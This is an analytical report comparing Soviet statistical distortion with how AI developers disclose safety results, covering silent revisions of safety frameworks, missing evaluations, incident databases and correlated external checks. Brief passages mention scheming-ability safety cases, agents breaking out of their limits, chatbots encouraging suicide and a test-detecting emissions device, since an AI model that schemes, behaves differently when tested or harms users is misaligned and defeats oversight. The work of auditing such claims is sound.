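The silence drew attention to infant mortality. Davis and Feshbach (1980), in *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's*, reconstructed the trend for the US Census Bureau. They used only material that the Soviet authorities had released, according to Nick Eberstadt's review in The New York Review of Books. After adding deaths that Soviet definitions left out, Feshbach estimated that the rate might have reached 40; the rates in Western Europe and the United States were below 13. Eberstadt wrote of "a devastating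 health crisis". The possible causes Davis and Feshbach gave included heavy drinking, repeated abortions, influenza and poor baby formula.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality* reported that a Soviet planning official, Alexander Smirnov, had publicly acknowledged a rise in infant mortality but attributed it to better collection of statistics, especially in Central Asia. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but American analysts took the explanation seriously. An August 1982 CIA memo, *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"*, said that the missing data was probably a sign of embarrassment, and that much of the increase in infant mortality could be due to fuller reporting.

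Better records can raise the recorded infant mortality rate because incomplete records may omit both the birth and the death of a baby who dies soon after being born. If a region has 1,000 births and 45 infant deaths, its true rate is 45 per 1,000 births. If officials don't register 20 of the babies who died, they record 25 deaths among 980 births, a rate of 25.5. If they later register 10 of those 20 babies, they record 35 deaths among 990 births, and the recorded rate rises to 35.4 even though the true rate hasn't changed.

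The geographic pattern fits this explanation. Between 1971 and 1976, reported infant mortality rose by 56 percent in the countryside, where registration was worst, and by 24 percent in the towns. An émigré writing as Maksudov, whose article the CIA attached to its memo, calculated that the reported rate in the Asian republics had stayed flat for 12 years and then risen by half in four. He found both trends suspicious and suggested that the earlier rates had been too low. He estimated the real national increase at 10 to 15 percent by assuming that the true rate in the Asian republics had risen by about 10 percent, as it had in Russia and Ukraine. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which rules out a large real rise in Central Asia, the point in dispute.

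In *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986), Anderson and Silver concluded that the evidence for any real increase in infant mortality since 1971 was weak. Official rates still understated infant mortality, because Soviet definitions left out some births and deaths. Even complete records would have needed an upward correction of 22 to 25 percent to meet international standards. In *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels* (1997), they also found strong evidence that some local officials had falsified data on infant deaths.

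The Soviet government also withheld adult death rates, and Anderson and Silver are confident that mortality among Russian men did rise substantially after the mid-1960s. So analysts were right to infer that officials disliked what the figures showed, but not that every hidden trend was as bad as it looked. Anderson and Silver warn against the common habit of trusting Soviet data only when they show something negative.

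### Safety frameworks that change without notice

AI developers rarely stop publishing altogether, but they do revise their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how much of what changed in a revision a reader could discover from the company's own account of it, such as a list of changes or an announcement.

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version that could be found of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and counted a change as material only if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

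Eight of the revisions came with a company account of the changes. A change counts as announced if the account would tell a reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It counts as partly announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. All other changes count as silent.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
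|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

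Completely unannounced changes made up 30 percent of the total. Adding the partly announced ones gives Zhu's headline figure of 64 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. They contained 88 material changes.

Google DeepMind, for example, changed the definition of one of its thresholds, which had referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause that left third-party testing to its own discretion. Its 12-item list of changes did not mention this.

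Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent were weakened, removed or moved to another document. This group makes up 48 percent of all changes when 173 new commitments are included. Companies did not fully announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. They said nothing at all about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings, a gap that chance could easily explain. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but described the weakenings less clearly. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

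Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The weakest part of the study is the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced" changes. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on this distinction was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure because the second coders mostly agreed on which changes were completely silent.

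A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, largely solves the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries missed two. Neither California nor the European Union requires a redline. California's SB 53 requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, and the EU code calls for an explanation of how and why the framework changed, but a company can satisfy both without listing each altered commitment.

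### System cards that came late or never

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model and that the early release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later, in August.

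These gaps are weak evidence of bad results because no American law required a card at the time and the companies' habits varied. A missing risk summary is now stronger evidence because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

Thin safety documentation is common among models that anyone can download. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had specific safety fields. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer and had almost nothing to do with the model's popularity. Comparing a card with the same developer's earlier cards would therefore help a reader judge whether an omission is unusual.

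Comparing a developer's successive safety reports can reveal that it has stopped rating a risk. OpenAI rated the risk from its models' ability to persuade people as "medium" in its system cards for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. Under its framework at the time, a model still rated "high" after safeguards could not be released. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, and the card for its next models, o3 and o4-mini, had no persuasion rating. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

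OpenAI announced this change and gave a reason. But the series ended one step below the level that would have stopped a release, and readers of the later cards could not tell whether newer models had become more persuasive.

### What transparency scores measure

Two public scorecards track how much AI companies disclose. Academic researchers compile one of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 items, such as whether they describe their training data. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

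The 2025 edition introduced new items and covered companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, that earlier editions had not scored, so the fall after 2024 does not by itself show that companies became more secretive. An average safety score has the same weakness when the set of tests changes.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. The panel relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that didn't disclose its good practices could get a low grade.

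Neither scorecard tests models, so a developer could earn full marks for disclosure by publishing alarming results in detail, and a low score doesn't prove that a developer's models are dangerous. The scores are most useful for judging how significant a missing result is. A missing result deserves more attention when the company normally discloses a great deal than when it discloses almost nothing.

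### How to keep track of what disappears

A reader can do much of this work with a spreadsheet. The first step is to save every system card and safety framework on the day it appears, since the company can replace the file later. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a framework's text without changing its web address or version label, and two of these changes were material. Zhu also recorded a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any character is altered. The Internet Archive holds copies of many older versions.

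The next step is to list every test in each card, with the score, the number of questions and attempts, the scoring rule and any threshold. The name of the test is not enough. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", which actually came from MATH-500, a smaller version of that benchmark. They recommend recording the exact version, subset and measure for each score. An invented comparison of two cards might look like this:

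| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks, 50 tasks, threshold 60% | 46% | 58% | Close to threshold |
| Dangerous biology | 71% of 200 questions | 65% of 120 questions | Changed definition |
| Persuasion | Medium | Not reported | Disappeared |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 98% | No change |

The reader then looks for an explanation of each mark. A developer may drop a test because every recent model gets a nearly perfect score, or because the answers have leaked into training data. It may also have moved the result to another document. The biology score fell, but the later model might be more dangerous if the company removed the 80 questions that models found easiest. The reader would settle this by asking the company to run both models on the same 120 questions.

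A ledger like this cannot reveal a test that the company has never mentioned. Finding one requires an insider or access to internal records.

### Why statistical tests need more numbers

Statisticians can sometimes detect unreliable figures from the numbers alone. About one person in ten should have a birth year ending in zero. In China's 1990 census, Anderson and Silver found that 14 percent of Uighur men in Xinjiang did. The group was too large for chance to explain the excess, which was a sign that people had guessed or rounded their ages, not of fraud. Soviet records showed the fewest infant deaths in December and the most in January, as would happen if registrars recorded some December deaths in January.

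A system card has too few numbers for this test. Among 50 scores, about five should end in zero, and an excess as large as the one in Xinjiang would raise that to seven. But honest reporting would produce seven or more about 23 percent of the time. An investigator would need roughly 500 independent scores to have a good chance of detecting the same excess.

Test scores also have uneven digits for innocent reasons. On a test with 50 questions, every percentage is an even number, and on a test with 20, every percentage ends in zero or five. Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of numbers in many large datasets begin with a 1, is also poorly suited to percentages because it works best for figures that range from tens to millions.

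Bunching tests check whether too many results fall just short of a threshold, much as falsified Soviet plan results fell just above 100 percent. Suppose honest results near the threshold are equally likely to fall on either side. With three such results, the probability that all fall below it by chance is one in eight. Nine or more out of ten below it would be much stronger evidence.

A developer could take years to produce ten such results, and they would not be independent, because each model resembles the one before. Models that improve steadily will also spend some time just below any threshold before they cross it. Pooling results from several companies would provide more data, but the companies use different tests and thresholds. Many thresholds have no number. Google DeepMind, for example, removed "2x" from its definition of accelerated research, which left investigators no number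 around which to look for bunching.

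## Evidence from harm to people

A reader who compares a company's old and new reports still depends on what the company publishes. Another way to check is to count the people harmed instead of relying on the reports, as American analysts did with Soviet infant deaths. The Soviet government ran the largest check of this kind on itself in January 1937, when its census-takers counted about 8 million fewer people than its statisticians had expected.

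### The census Stalin suppressed

In January 1934 Stalin told a Communist Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million. The statistical office's internal estimate was 160.5 million, according to *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001). Mikhail Kurman, who worked at the office, recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million on his own initiative and told the head of the office that he himself knew which figure to give. In December 1935 Stalin said that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. Together, the two claims implied a population of about 177 million by January 1937.

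The statisticians expected a population of about 170 million. They had started from the 1926 census, added registered births and subtracted registered deaths. But clerks had not registered many of the millions of deaths in the famine of 1932–33, which followed the state's seizure of grain and its drive to force peasants into collective farms. In Kiev in 1933, street cleaners picked up 9,472 bodies, and officials registered only 3,991 of the deaths. A tally based on the register would still have counted the other 5,481 people as alive.

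A census could correct this error because it counts the living, whether or not deaths were recorded. On January 6, 1937, census-takers counted 162,003,225 people. The head of the statistical office, Ivan Kraval', ordered recounts wherever they might have missed someone. Recounts in 25,000 settlements found only 4,887 more people.

Kraval' (1937), in *Report on the Census*, gave Stalin the true total and told him that the running tally had been "steeply inflated", which he blamed on badly organised registry offices. He softened the news by pointing out that the population was growing faster than Britain's, Germany's or America's, and by linking the low numbers in farming regions to resistance by kulaks, the better-off peasants, without mentioning the famine.

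Police arrested Kurman and three senior colleagues that March, and Kraval' soon afterwards. The state shot Kraval', while Kurman survived the camps and wrote his memoirs. Tolts notes that the state executed three successive heads of the statistical office between 1937 and 1939. In September 1937 the government declared the census invalid. Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, describes its data as exceptionally thorough and thinks leaders suppressed the census largely because it pointed to many deaths from famine. They also disliked the finding that more than half of the people who answered a question about religion said they were believers.

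Historians disagree about who had inflated the earlier estimates. In *A Note on Demographic Data*, Wheatcroft (2000) traces them to Kraval', whose figures Stalin and the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, then quoted. Wheatcroft thinks the state punished Kraval' mainly for misleading it. Kurman blames Stalin in his memoir. Either way, the next statisticians had good reason to produce the number their leaders expected. Stalin announced a population of 170 million in 1939, before he could have received the results of a new census, and officials then published 170.6 million. In *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*, Tolts supports an estimate of 167.6 million.

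TIME reported in 1939 that the suppression of the census and the disappearance of the statisticians had raised doubts abroad about the country's strength. But without the count, outsiders could not measure the losses. In *Excess Collectivization Deaths 1929–1933*, published in 1984, Rosefielde still had to address an official estimate that the Soviet population was 165.7 million in 1933. If that estimate were correct, the mass deaths must have come later.

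### From missing people to famine deaths

In March 1937 Kurman had to explain the gap of 8 million. Wheatcroft lists the parts of his answer:

| Kurman's explanation | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| Kazakhs who had migrated to China | 2 |
| Overcount in the 1926 census | 1.5 |
| Undercount in the 1937 census | 1 |
| Unregistered deaths in 1933 | 1 |
| Unregistered deaths in other years | 1 to 1.5 |
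| Unregistered people in the secret police's system | 1 to 1.5 |
| Total | 7.5 to 8.5 |

Clerks had registered about 2.5 million excess deaths. Adding the million unregistered deaths of 1933 gives 3.5 million famine deaths. But Kurman was writing for officials who did not want to hear about a famine, so he had a motive to make the other items large.

Later researchers divided the same gap differently. V. V. Tsaplin thought that the 1937 census had missed fewer people, so he attributed a million of the missing to unregistered famine deaths instead and estimated 4.5 million deaths in total. The demographers Andreev, Darskii and Kharkova estimated more than 7 million in 1933 alone. They argued that many babies had died without clerks recording their births or deaths, so both figures needed large corrections.

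Wheatcroft thinks they assigned too much of the correction to one year. They attributed the fall in registered births before mid-1933 to poor record-keeping, but he points out that abortions in Moscow and Leningrad rose from about 190,000 in 1931 to 222,000 in 1932, which suggests that births really were falling. He estimates that 6 to 7 million people died in the famine from 1931 to 1933.

Demographers have done the same subtraction for Ukraine, using the 1926 census and the archived results of the 1939 census. In *The Great Famine*, Vallin, Mesle and colleagues calculated that Ukraine would have had 35.5 million people in 1939 without the crisis, but census-takers counted 30.9 million. Of the 4.6 million missing people, they attribute 1.1 million to births that never happened, 0.9 million to deportation, and 2.6 million to excess deaths.

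*Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* (Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there were 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* attributes the difference between the two estimates largely to their assumptions about emigration. A census can show that millions of people are missing, but researchers need other evidence to work out how many died and why.

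### What AI incident databases record

Nobody keeps a full count of the harm done by AI, and most of it would not show up in national statistics. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and chance alone can move that total by a few hundred. If chatbots caused 50 of those deaths, nobody could tell from the total. Investigators therefore have to collect individual cases.

Three public databases record AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the three, removed duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

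They then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to investors before and after each incident. Half the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

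Alphabet, Google's parent company, has warned of some types of harm from its products in its filings, but not others. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm the company had already warned of. The same month, changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and none of its filings covered that type of harm.

The study shows that a reader who relied on the filings would have learned very little about harm to anyone other than the company. These omissions do not mean that the companies lied, because American securities law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors. The study leaves out private companies such as OpenAI.

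The databases also have large gaps. The AI Incident Database draws on news and other media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to incidents with general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Neither California nor the EU has to publish the reports it receives.

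Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They also point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how many people use AI, how often it harms them, and how often somebody reports the harm.

The number of recorded incidents could triple, from 40 to 120, without any change in the risk to each user. This would happen if use doubled and the share of incidents that reach the press rose from 10 to 15 percent, because actual incidents would then have doubled too, from 400 to 800.

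Child-safety reports can rise even faster for reasons unrelated to what AI models do. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while screening its AI training data, and a company that did no such screening would have had no such findings to report.

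### Company figures beside outside figures

In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

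Six of the 12 entries were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three described many people at once. One of the last three relied on an OpenAI statement, so the outside figure was not fully independent of the company. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the entries represented two instances of harm for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from the three broad entries, while individual cases rose only from two to six.

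The 1.2 million and the 12 do not conflict, because OpenAI counted people worldwide who raised the subject, while the database recorded publicised bad responses in the United States. To judge the safeguards, a reader would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly to those 1.2 million people. OpenAI said that an updated model had behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. But it had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the remaining 9 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT responds badly to ordinary users.

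Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and denied that it had caused his death.

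Both sides' counts could be accurate. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide, so some replies may be counted in both the 1,275 mentions and the 100 or more directions to seek help. Neither figure shows what share of the replies he received were dangerous. The court also has to consider what would have happened without the chatbot, which cannot be determined from message counts.

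On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. So a model that passes a test of single questions may fail after hundreds of messages.

The third comparison concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. On January 14, 2026, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok, adding "Literally zero." The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days. It judged that 101 of the sampled images sexualised children.

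That is about 0.5 percent of the sample, which implies roughly 23,000 such images in total. Because of sampling error, the true number could be about 4,500 higher or lower. The group also counted images of children in underwear or swimwear, while Musk spoke only of nakedness, so his statement could be literally true and still be misleading about the harm.

Outsiders could draw that sample because Grok posted its images in public. Most conversations with chatbots are private, and usually only the developer can sample them at random. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found that about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. No outsider has a comparable sample with which to check that rate.

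### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate how much is missing from both. Biologists count animals with this method, called capture–recapture. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later catch another batch. The fewer tagged fish they find in the second batch, the more fish there must be in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula for the total, which is the product of the two sample sizes divided by the number that appear in both.

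Suppose one database lists 200 AI incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database then contains 15 percent of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 15 percent of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. The two databases together list 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, so 680 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is only 30, chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of nearly 300 in either direction.

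The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption. If shared news stories raise the overlap from 30 to 90, the estimate falls to 200 × 150 / 90, or about 333, although the true total is still 1,000. The databases together contain 260 different incidents, so an investigator would conclude that the databases had missed only 73 incidents when they had missed 740.

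The estimate can also be too high. If the investigator fails to notice that ten pairs of entries describe the same events, the counted overlap falls from 30 to 20 and the estimate rises to 1,500. Matching is difficult when one database lists a lawsuit under the date of the death and the other lists it under the date of the complaint.

Researchers already use the method for other kinds of harm. In a 2006 study, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues estimated that the national monitoring system missed up to 68 percent of workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate deaths at sea that several reporting systems may all have missed.

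Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI incidents. Theodoro (2026) came closest in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, using the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from their activity logs. A separate ledger recorded every action, so Theodoro could compare each estimate with the true number.

In the main test, Theodoro shut down and restarted the programs that relayed two of the logs, so both lost records. A third source recorded what the agents had changed by the end. Theodoro set aside 23 runs because of faulty data. In the remaining 277, the 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 runs when it was based on all three sources, but in only 10 when it was based on the two logs.

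In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20 percent more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19 percent of the time but was barely wider than before, so an analyst who saw only the result would have had no warning that it was wrong.

For AI incidents, a second news database would therefore add little. Court records, coroners' findings or complaints to a consumer agency would be better, because they miss incidents for different reasons than the news does. They would still overlap somewhat with the news, since journalists read lawsuits and families sometimes sue after reading about similar cases.

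### Harms that have not happened yet

The worst dangers described in system cards, such as a model helping someone to cause an epidemic, may leave no victims to count until it is too late to prevent the catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is unlikely. Even if the chance were 26 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of ten years without one. Past years also provide little evidence about a model much more capable than any before it.

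Other industries partly solve this problem by recording near misses, which are far more common than disasters. Wei and Heim describe the American system for aviation as the gold standard. Aviation workers send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, so they have less reason to fear punishment. A similar system for AI could collect cases where a model gave part of a dangerous answer, or where an agent broke out of its limits and staff stopped it in time. It would depend on people inside the companies noticing these events and being willing to report them.

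## When checks disagree, and how far the Soviet comparison holds

Every check on a developer's safety claims misses some distortions, so a careful reader will want several. Extra checks help less if they fail for the same reasons.

### Why ten checks can be worse than two

Suppose a company publishes a distorted safety result, and three outside checks would each miss the distortion 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three rely on the same company data and miss the distortion only when that data hides it, they fail together, and the distortion gets through 20 percent of the time.

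Most real checks are only partly independent. If half of each check's misses come from the shared data and half from its own mistakes, all three miss the distortion about 10.1 percent of the time. Adding seven more checks of the same kind lowers that only to 10.0 percent. Two fully independent checks would both miss it 4 percent of the time.

Shared errors matter just as much when checks disagree. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 safety reports are distorted, and each check also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest reports. One check flags a report, and two others find nothing wrong. If the checks are independent, this would happen for about 3 of the 100 distorted reports and about 41 of the 900 honest ones, so the chance that the report is distorted is only about 7 percent.

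Now suppose the two checks that raised no alarm relied on data the company had edited, so they would have found nothing whether or not the report was distorted. Their results are then not evidence either way, and the estimate depends only on the first check. That check raises an alarm about 80 of the distorted reports and 45 of the honest ones, so the chance of distortion is 64 percent.

When checks disagree, a reader should ask whether each one could have detected the problem, rather than side with the majority. The captured Soviet plan for 1941 matched the published figures, but it could not have exposed false reports from factories, so the match was no reason to disbelieve the emigrants who described such reports. More counts of Soviet tractors could not have settled the dispute over the CIA's estimates either, because that dispute was largely about quality and prices.

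### What each check needs from the developer

An outsider may depend on an AI developer for access to its models or staff, for data, for money, or for permission to publish.

| Check | Access | Data | Money | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | None | Some company statements | None | Not needed |
| Repeating a test on a released model | The public product | Test conditions | Sometimes | Usually not needed |
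| Testing a model before release | The unreleased model | Test conditions | Varies | Depends on the agreement |
| Reviewing internal records | Files and staff | Nearly everything | Sometimes free use of models | Company may redact |
| Criticising a published safety case | None | The published text | None | Not needed |
| Comparing old and new documents | None | The published texts | None | Not needed |
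| Employees' accounts | A job | What the employee saw | Pay and shares | Contracts may restrict it, within legal limits |
| Incident and court records | None | Some chat logs and usage figures | None | Not needed, but judges can seal documents |

Two checks near the middle of the table, critiquing a safety case and comparing successive documents, need neither money nor permission. But they are not fully independent, because both use only what the company chose to publish and would miss a test that the company never mentions. An evaluator with internal records might find that test but be unable to describe it, as METR's redacted work at Anthropic suggests. Incident records are a better complement to either kind of check, because the people who file complaints and lawsuits do not rely on the company's reports.

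Outsiders can also share errors that have nothing to do with the developer. For example, two evaluators who use the same AI judge to score answers will make many of the same mistakes.

The checks that require the least cooperation from a developer usually reveal the least about what its unreleased models can do. An evaluator who wants to know more has to ask the company for access, which gives it some control over the work.

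### What AI developers share with Soviet ministries

The most obvious similarity is that Soviet managers and AI developers both gain from reporting success, although the link is looser in AI. Soviet managers lost their bonuses if they reported a missed target. Nobody has shown that an AI developer pays its staff for reassuring safety results, but a bad result can delay a launch, and many employees own shares that gain value from successful launches. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or approve a model early so that it meets its release date.

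In both cases, the report's writers also know far more than its readers. Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most external evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Even those with more access usually examined a model at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back.

The third similarity is an audience that prefers good news. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord on AI safety with leading AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that has asked for optimism may not welcome an alarming test result. But other official readers want warnings, and the UK's AISI has published several. The Soviet leadership was similarly divided, because its planners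 needed true figures but its politicians often did not.

These similarities are good reasons to look for managed reporting at AI developers. They are not evidence of how much of it there is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have competitors, can be sued, face a free press and employ people who can resign and talk. A Soviet ministry had to worry about almost none of this, and the Soviet state shot the head of its statistical office after his census contradicted Stalin. The pressures on AI developers have already had practical effects. A journalist's report led OpenAI to drop the exit terms that kept former staff quiet, a lawsuit revealed tallies of dangerous messages, and Anthropic and OpenAI found faults in each other's models.

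An AI developer that invented a test result would therefore run a serious risk of exposure. Rivals and courts are less effective against a changed definition or a missing test, which may break no law. This objection is therefore weakest for the kinds of distortion most relevant to the Soviet comparison, since much of the exaggeration in Soviet totals came from definitions, weights and omissions. Rivals may also be reluctant to expose one another. Brundage and colleagues point out that one company's accident can set back a whole industry, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did.

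Another objection is that AI developers mostly set their own safety thresholds, whereas Moscow told a steelworks how much steel to make. That removes one motive for fraud, because a company that cannot meet its own standard can rewrite it. If AI developers do distort their reports, they probably falsely claim to have met a target less often than Soviet factories did, and redefine the target more often. Zhu's count of weakened commitments in revised safety frameworks fits that expectation but does not prove it.

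Safety also can't be added up like steel, which makes the checker's job harder because nobody can fall back on tonnages when the total looks wrong. This difference weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because the most misleading Soviet figures were the totals for industry as a whole, in which statisticians combined unlike goods. An average safety score has the same fault. Issues in Science and Technology recommends keeping the measures apart. For software that screens job applicants, for example, it suggests separate figures for accuracy, equal selection rates between groups, and stability when the applicants come from different backgrounds. A company can then no longer offset a bad result on one measure with a good result on another.

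The speed at which AI models change is a more serious difficulty. A steelworks that an American engineer visited in 1958 was much the same a year later. AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra's successor ten weeks after OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. At that pace, reviewers might not finish reviewing one model until after the next had appeared.

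Developers sometimes deal with this by assuming that a result will hold for a while. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind treated a score below its alert threshold as enough to cover any model developed before the next regular test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the company would spend the months between tests trying to improve some of the abilities in question. For instance, a model's awareness of its own situation makes it more useful as a product but also more capable of scheming. The paper says the safety case should specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

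Specialists on the Soviet economy had decades to correct their mistakes, and some of the most careful work on hidden inflation appeared after the state had collapsed. Nobody can wait that long to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. But if a developer keeps a model's weights and the settings of the original test, an evaluator can run the same test again years later, whereas no economist could go back and measure the Soviet harvest of 1937. Repeating the test would help to establish whether the company's past reports were reliable, and so how far to trust its next one.

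### English hospitals and Volkswagen

Some of these objections are weaker against other precedents. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examines the targets that the British government set for the English health service. From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings, and managers whose organisations got no stars could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror" and drew on studies of Soviet planning to describe how managers responded. Some limited their results so that the next target would not be higher, some aimed to do no better than the target, and some neglected work that was not measured.

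Ambulance services, for example, had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded a cluster of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. In 2001 national auditors reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting the records of nearly 6,000 patients.

All this happened in a country with courts, newspapers, an opposition and staff who could leave, so these freedoms do not prevent gaming by themselves, though they did help people discover it. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported waiting times had improved dramatically, but could not tell how much of the improvement was real because nobody had audited the figures systematically. The health service is a better match than Soviet industry for the society in which AI developers work, but a worse match in another way, because a government set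 the targets and managers could not change them.

Volkswagen resembles an AI developer more closely than the Soviet state does, because it was a private company that sold a product, competed with others and had to satisfy regulators. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and made the car run more cleanly during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured while driving Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The following year, American regulators accused the company of cheating.

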